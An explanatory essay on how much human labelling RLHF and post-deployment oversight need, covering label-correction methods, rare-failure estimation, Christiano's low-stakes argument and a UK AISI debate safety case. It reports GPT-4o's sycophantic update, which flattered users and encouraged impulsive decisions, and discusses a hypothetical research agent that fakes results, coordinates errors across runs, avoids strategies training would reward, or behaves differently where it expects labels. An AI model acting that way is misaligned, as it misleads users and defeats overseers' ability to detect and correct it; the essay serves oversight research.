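The reason cheap labels disagree with the true standard also matters. Collecting more labels averages out raters' random mistakes, but not a shared preference for long answers. A low agreement rate therefore overstates the problem if most of the disagreement is random. The expensive labels are imperfect too. If their correlation with the true standard is 0.95, the break-even point for the cheap ones falls to 0.78.

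For a machine judge that costs 1 cent a label, the same formula gives a break-even correlation of 0.72 with the expert labels, or agreement on 76% of pairs. This assumes 100 million labels, far more than any test of the bound has used, and excludes the cost of generating the responses. But current judges are often close to that level of agreement, so it is worth asking how much a small number of human labels can improve them.

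### Human labels for the cases a machine gets wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and then used human labels to correct it. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for labels that conflicted with the reward model's scores. They reversed a label automatically when the conflict was strong and had humans label the less clear cases.

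The researchers trained the next reward model on these human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the machine labels that looked most reliable. They ran about five rounds of this process on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the rest.

The reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on test comparisons with human labels for 6% of the dialogue dataset, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summarisation dataset, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. The researchers then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policies' responses to the starting model's.

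| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on chosen cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without any human labels, five rounds of the same process raised accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.7%. The reward model could find doubtful labels but could not reliably correct them on its own.

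The "human" standard in these experiments was unusually easy to learn. The researchers reversed 20–25% of the original human labels to match a reward model's preferences, which probably removed much of the ordinary disagreement between people. Bai's reward models, trained on the same kind of dialogue data, matched crowdworkers' choices at most 74% of the time. Therefore, 90% accuracy is not a realistic target for raw human labels, and a real project could need a share of human labels well above 6%.

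Even when people label only 6% of the pairs, they account for most of the cost. Labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost $1,000 for the machine, at a cent a pair, and $6,000 for crowd workers, at a dollar a pair. Having people label every pair would cost $100,000.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 labels, compared with 50,000 for its baseline. A small classifier labels the remaining pairs using a language model's internal activations. When the researchers trained a policy on these labels with IPO, a relative of DPO, people preferred it to the baseline in 76.2% of comparisons. With DPO, the policy did worse than the baseline. Because the human evaluation was small and the result reversed with the training method, this is weak evidence that 500 labels can generally replace 50,000.

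### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A team can also use a stronger judge during policy training, when the reward model has to score new responses. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two responses is better. The model also estimates how far each new pair is from its training data. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict.

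The method ignores uncertainty about pairs on which people would disagree, because a stronger judge could not resolve it. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

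Sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs produced more than a third of the possible improvement. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which good style often hides bad content, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% when 44% of the pairs were sent and to 88.1% when all were. Easy savings are therefore less likely on material that is difficult for the small model throughout.

The effect on a trained policy was smaller. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, was 29.8% when 18% of pairs went to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when a similar number went at random, and 28.1% when none did. DeepSeek-R1 did not judge every pair in any run, so it is unclear how much more a team could gain by paying for that.

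Speed is another reason to send only some pairs to the judge. Scoring RewardBench took 107 seconds with the small model alone, 245 seconds with 9% of pairs sent to the judge, and 1,113 seconds with all of them sent. Much of the delay came from a limit of 200 requests a minute to the judge. The same method could send uncertain pairs to people, as the researchers suggest, but policy training would have to wait for their answers or continue without them.

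### Subtracting the judge's bias

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to estimate the bias in machine labels and subtract it. Simply mixing a few human labels into a large set of machine labels does not remove the bias, because the machine labels outnumber the human ones.

Suppose a machine judge prefers the longer summary in 70% of a very large set of pairs. In a smaller set with labels from both sources, the judge prefers the longer summary 68% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The estimated bias is 13 percentage points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 57%. Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the training loss:

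$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}=\ell^{\text{large}}_{\text{machine}}-\left(\ell^{\text{small}}_{\text{machine}}-\ell^{\text{small}}_{\text{human}}\right)$$

They also reweight the smaller set to resemble the larger one, since the two may contain different kinds of responses.

In the summarisation experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels in place of people. A small Qwen3 model was deliberately biased towards longer summaries, so it agreed with those labels only 63% of the time. The table shows how often Haiku preferred the trained policy's summaries to the reference ones.

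| Share of trusted labels | DPO on mixed labels | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Correction with 10% trusted labels did slightly better than simple mixing with 30%. With only trusted labels, the win rate was 81.6%, so much of the gap remained. The correction also helped less, adding 0.4 to 2.2 points, when the judge of the summaries was a GPT model not used for the labelling.

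None of these comparisons included a policy trained on the trusted labels alone, which could have done as well. In the example above, 1,000 human labels alone would estimate the preference for longer summaries with a standard error of 1.6 points. The correction reduces this error to 1.2 points if the judge and the people disagree on 15% of pairs, but increases it to 1.8 if they disagree on 35%. The judges in these experiments disagreed with the trusted labels on 33% to 37% of pairs, so the machine labels may have added little. A team should measure how often its judge agrees with people before assuming that a correction will make the cheap labels worthwhile.

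### Human effort behind the machine's labels

When a machine judge makes most of the labels, people can have more influence by improving the judge than by adding labels themselves. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People labelled a much smaller set, and the researchers looked for pairs where the current reward model's preference differed from the human label. Machine judges then labelled similar pairs, with the most relevant human-labelled examples included in their instructions.

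In a one-round test, filtering new data with machine judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. When the machine judges were shown related human examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with machine judges alone.

The quality of the human work mattered at least as much. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each question should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also letting them use search engines and language models to check facts and run code increased it to 3.2. Labels from better-equipped annotators presumably cost more, but eight times the gain could justify a much higher price.

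In an earlier version of the dataset, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the first model. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, however, was enough for a model to beat the best previous open reward model, which was nearly nine times its size.

Machine-made labels also make samples per label a misleading measure of human oversight. With $S$ policy samples, $M$ machine labels and $H$ human judgements,

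$$\frac{S}{H}=\frac{S}{M}\times\frac{M}{H}$$

Suppose 1,000 human judgements guide a judge model that labels 500,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on those pairs scores a million samples. The ratio is only two samples per machine label, but 1,000 per human judgement. If the judge model's criteria differ from what people want, all 500,000 labels can contain the same mistake.

The ratio can change without any change in human effort, depending on whether AI verdicts count as labels. Xu and Lu's policy produced about 80,000 samples, or 12 for each human comparison used to train the reward model. Counting DeepSeek-R1's 21,363 verdicts as labels too would reduce this to about three samples per label.

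Some recent models no longer use a separate scalar reward model. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 grades its own responses against written criteria, and Kimi K3 uses an agent that writes its own criteria and ranks responses in a tournament. Every sample can then have its own machine judgement, so samples per label would be about one or less. Humans contribute through the judge's training data and any guidance it receives, which a count of labels doesn't measure. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that responses given a 70% chance of being better are better 70% of the time.

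### Thumbs-up feedback at OpenAI

Users of a popular product supply feedback at almost no cost per label. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

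The ratings were of some use because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable of two acceptable answers, as Meta found when its own thumbs-up data rewarded flattery. Cheap labels seem, in this case, to identify bad responses well and the best ones poorly. More ratings of the same kind would have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely without correcting the problem. But OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

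The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and used measures that included thumbs-up ratings, so the trial partly measured what training had rewarded. The results of the trial and most of the automatic evaluations were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

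OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. Expert judgement alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI had not explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

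## Rare failures and continued labelling after deployment

GPT-4o flattered users in so many conversations that labellers looking for flattery would have found it in a modest random sample. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses is much harder to catch.

Suppose a policy generates two million samples during training and 200 of them, or one in 10,000, contain a serious failure, such as dangerous medical advice. If people judge samples drawn uniformly at random, they will find about 6 failures on average with 60,000 labels and about 0.5 with 5,000. A team with 5,000 labels has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. With 300 labels, which may be all a project can collect when each takes an expert an hour, the chance is 97%.

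Each comparison covers two samples, so labellers see twice as many rare failures per label on average, but the label records only which response was worse. A clumsy answer and a dangerous one get the same label if the labeller prefers the other response.

Failures this rare barely affect measures of average quality. A reward model that misjudged every pair containing such a failure would lose about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. The standard error of measured accuracy on a test set of 60,000 comparisons is about nine times as large as that loss.

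Some rare failures become easier to catch as training goes on. If the reward model overrates a failure, the policy produces it more often, and labellers soon see it in new samples. Failures that depend on unusual prompts stay rare, because policy training doesn't change how often users send those prompts. If users send such a prompt once in 10,000 times, a policy that always fails on it will still show that failure in only about one sample in 10,000.

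### Searching for failures instead of sampling

A team can catch more failures by labelling the samples most likely to be failures. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of the two million samples, and these include 180 of the 200 failures. Labelling 5,000 randomly chosen flagged samples would catch about 45 failures, compared with an average of 0.5 if the 5,000 were drawn from all two million.

The team still wouldn't know about the other 20 failures. It could label 5,000 unflagged samples at random, but it would probably find nothing. A random sample of $n$ with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$. For 5,000 samples that is 6 in 10,000, so the result would be consistent with nearly 1,200 failures among the unflagged samples.

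Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use targeted search to estimate the overall failure rate. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million uniformly drawn samples. To need fewer, they learn a distribution $Q$ that favours inputs on which the model tends to fail, then correct for the imbalance:

$$\hat p=\frac{w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_nf_n}{n},\qquad w_i=\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}$$

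Here $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on input $z_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the ordinary distribution of inputs. If an input is ten times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

The method works when failures cluster. On one template for school mathematics problems, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many samples as the method to reach the same precision. But a failure in that test meant that the majority vote of 16 attempts was wrong. With votes of four attempts on the same problems, uniform sampling needed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many samples. Voting filters out random errors and leaves systematic ones, so the method may help much less with a product that answers each question once.

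Failures can also be rare among the possible answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer.

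To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, researchers altered a model's internal activations so that it refused less often, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. But each estimate holds only for the exact prompt. Rewording one question raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

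An automatic judge scored all these answers. The method needs about 500 samples to estimate a probability of one in 10,000, so having people judge the answers to all 313 requests would take 156,500 labels, more than twice the early summarisation budgets. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by shifting sampling towards half-written responses that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the very rarest outputs, one established method often finds no input that triggers them and then estimates their probability as zero.

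People can also search for failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to filter descriptions of injuries out of a language model's text with a classifier. Contractors looked for examples that got past the classifier, and the researchers trained it on what they found. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors could still find failures after this training, but took about twice as long. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool and from 20 to 44 without one.

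### Christiano's low-stakes argument

How much the missed failures matter depends on what each one costs. Paul Christiano, who led the Atari experiments, considers the case where each costs little. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, argues that continued training can then keep the total harm small, even if nobody foresees the failures. The argument has five premises:

- No single decision can reduce total utility by more than a small amount, $\rho$.
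- Developers can train the system on everything up to one decision before it makes the decision $k$ steps later. He calls $k$ the latency.
- The training data come from decisions the system actually makes in use.
- The training objective scores those decisions correctly.
- Training learns about as quickly as theory predicts for simpler models.

Over $T$ decisions, the system's total utility then falls short of an aligned system's by at most an amount proportional to

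$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

For each decision, the proof measures the utility lost by making it instead of the aligned one, assuming that every later decision is aligned. These losses add up exactly to the total shortfall, so keeping their sum small is an ordinary online-learning problem. When users or circumstances change, the system does worse until new data reveal the problem and retraining corrects it. The square-root bound is a theorem for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour there.

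The average shortfall per decision shrinks as $T$ grows, but possibly very slowly. Since $T$ decisions can lose at most $\rho T$, the bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds $k^2$, ignoring constant factors. A service that makes a million decisions a day and retrains weekly has a latency $k$ of seven million decisions, so it would have to run for more than 130,000 years before the bound became informative. With hourly retraining, it would take less than five years. Real systems may well learn faster than this worst case, but the guarantee has little value without quick retraining.

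This retraining needs fresh feedback, and Christiano discusses its cost in his Arbital essay on efficient feedback. New models give different answers and encounter different situations, so developers can't reuse one database of judgements for all of them. For example, users may respond to a chatbot's mistakes in ways that rarely occur in human conversation. He suggests using a learned evaluator, asking people about the most informative cases, and combining their feedback with cheaper data. He also notes that comparisons may stay useful for longer than absolute scores, which would need adjusting as the system improved and the standard rose.

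### How well the premises hold

Developers can make errors more reversible by limiting what a system can do. Christiano's first premise excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. Ordinary products come closer to meeting this premise but don't fully meet it. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within four days, but the withdrawal could not undo any impulsive decisions users had already made. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a trivial error may be repeated thousands of times before the next retraining. Christiano acknowledges that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

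Labels have to arrive before the behaviour changes again. Meta's reward models lost most of their advantage over guessing within about a month, so a labelling contract that takes weeks leaves little margin. Teams can use warning signs such as implausible win rates to decide when to hurry, but these signs do not make the labels arrive sooner. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats delay as a separate problem from the number of labels. Late labels make online training less effective, and agents that must wait for people to review risky actions get less done.

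The labelled sample also has to represent what the system does in use. Thumbs-up ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and pairs selected for uncertainty contain too many hard cases, so neither can replace a random sample. If the policy can detect which situations people will label, its behaviour there is weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

Christiano's proof needs a training signal that is correct on average, even if noisy. Accurate human scores on random decisions would provide one, but a reward model trained on those scores makes systematic errors on some kinds of text, which the proof does not cover. Scoring more samples does not average these errors out. With many samples per label, the argument therefore works only if each refresh corrects the reward model on the outputs the policy now produces.

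The hardest premise to check is that the overseer judges correctly. If labellers consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one, more labels will make the system more persuasive without making it more accurate. Hilton (2022) warns in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* that such errors become worse as models become more capable. The formal bound may still hold, but only relative to the labellers' mistaken standard.

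### How many labels detection would take

Christiano's bound contains no label rate, because it assumes that every decision has a correct score. A simple calculation gives a minimum. Suppose $F$ failures occur between one retraining and the next, and people label a random share $s$ of all decisions. They miss every failure with probability $(1-s)^F$. Keeping that below 5% requires

$$s\ge 1-0.05^{1/F}\approx\frac{3}{F}$$

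where the approximation holds when $F$ is large. The table assumes a million decisions between retrainings and five minutes per label.

| Failures before the next retraining | Share of decisions to label | Labels | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | 21,600 |
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 | 79,200 |

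A developer that can tolerate 1,000 failures between retrainings needs about six weeks of one person's labelling to be fairly sure of seeing at least one, while a developer that can tolerate only ten has to label a quarter of everything the system does. These figures are minimums because they assume that labellers recognise every failure they see. Seeing one failure may also be enough to raise an alarm but not to train a reward model to penalise it.

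There appears to be no published estimate of the labelling rate that a real deployed system would need. Hilton, who also worked on Gao's overoptimization experiments, treats even the total amount of human data as an open question. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and a capable enough model might need very little data to understand what "be aligned" means. But models will also take on harder and more specialised tasks, and developers may trust human data more than data from other models.

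A commenter on Hilton's post suggests aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton replies that recent projects had used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford more than 100 times as much if necessary. Both figures are intuitions about training as a whole, not rates of labelling after deployment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's debate sketch

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built the low-stakes argument into a fuller plan. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data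 centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results.

The case rests on four claims. First, training has taught the agent to play a debate game nearly as well as possible. Second, good play leads to correct answers in all but a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases. Third, continued training keeps the error rate during deployment below $\varepsilon$, which is slightly higher than $\varepsilon'$. Fourth, an agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

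The third claim puts Christiano's argument into practice. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the agent on the results every $k$ steps. The total shortfall is then at most proportional to

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because even ideal play in the game leaves some errors. The company must therefore be able to tolerate a constant error rate, however quickly it retrains.

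For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues propose estimating how many bad actions sabotage would take and showing that the agent cannot take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent would make ten errors per run on average. If errors were independent, it would make 30 or more in about one run in four million.

But the researchers assume that the agent may coordinate its errors to do as much harm as possible. An average of ten errors per run could also mean 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, which an average error rate does not provide.

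The sketch requires a verdict on every action, but these verdicts come from a model that simulates human judges. Buhl and colleagues give no figure for the human labels needed to train or check this model. Confirming that it is wrong in less than 0.1% of cases would take about 3,000 human verdicts that all match its own, and confirming less than 0.01% would take about 30,000. People disagree with each other too often for every verdict to match, so researchers would also have to separate the model's systematic errors from ordinary differences of opinion.

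Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry more about biases that many judges share. UK AISI's alignment team suggests changing the debate protocol so that it detects when human mistakes on a small, unknown share of questions could reverse the answer, and then reports the answer as uncertain.

The researchers do not think current techniques can support a strong version of the case. For example, they have no reliable way to show that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for giving less attention than safety-critical industries do to risks throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to a case based only on tests before release, because the sketch depends on training that continues during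 use.

### When one failure is enough

Continued labelling cannot guarantee that a policy will never fail, so it is not enough when a single failure is intolerable. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A label on that decision might prevent another accident, but it would arrive after the pedestrian had been hit.

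Random testing before deployment can't provide the guarantee either. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion decisions, people would have to judge three billion decisions without finding a failure. At five minutes per decision, that would take about 120,000 working years.

Christiano proposes labelling imagined situations. Before deployment, an overseer can judge any record of observations and actions, even if the events never happened. There are too many possible environments for developers to run the system in all of them and train it on each catastrophe until none remain, so he suggests training a second AI to look for situations in which the system fails. Before each real episode, this adversary makes a set number of attempts to cause a catastrophe, and each success becomes a training example.

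The guarantee depends on the adversary, which may miss a situation that later arises in the real world. Christiano doesn't expect the method to work on its own. The number of samples per label is of little use here, because the labels need to cover the dangerous situations. A thousand labels on well-chosen emergencies could do more to prevent a catastrophe than a million on ordinary outputs.

Buhl and colleagues consider assessing actions before the agent carries them out. The agent would propose many candidate actions, and the developers would apply something like online training to these candidates to correct mistakes before they did any harm. Buhl and colleagues think this might control the error rate in high-stakes settings, but it would not fully establish that the remaining errors were harmless.
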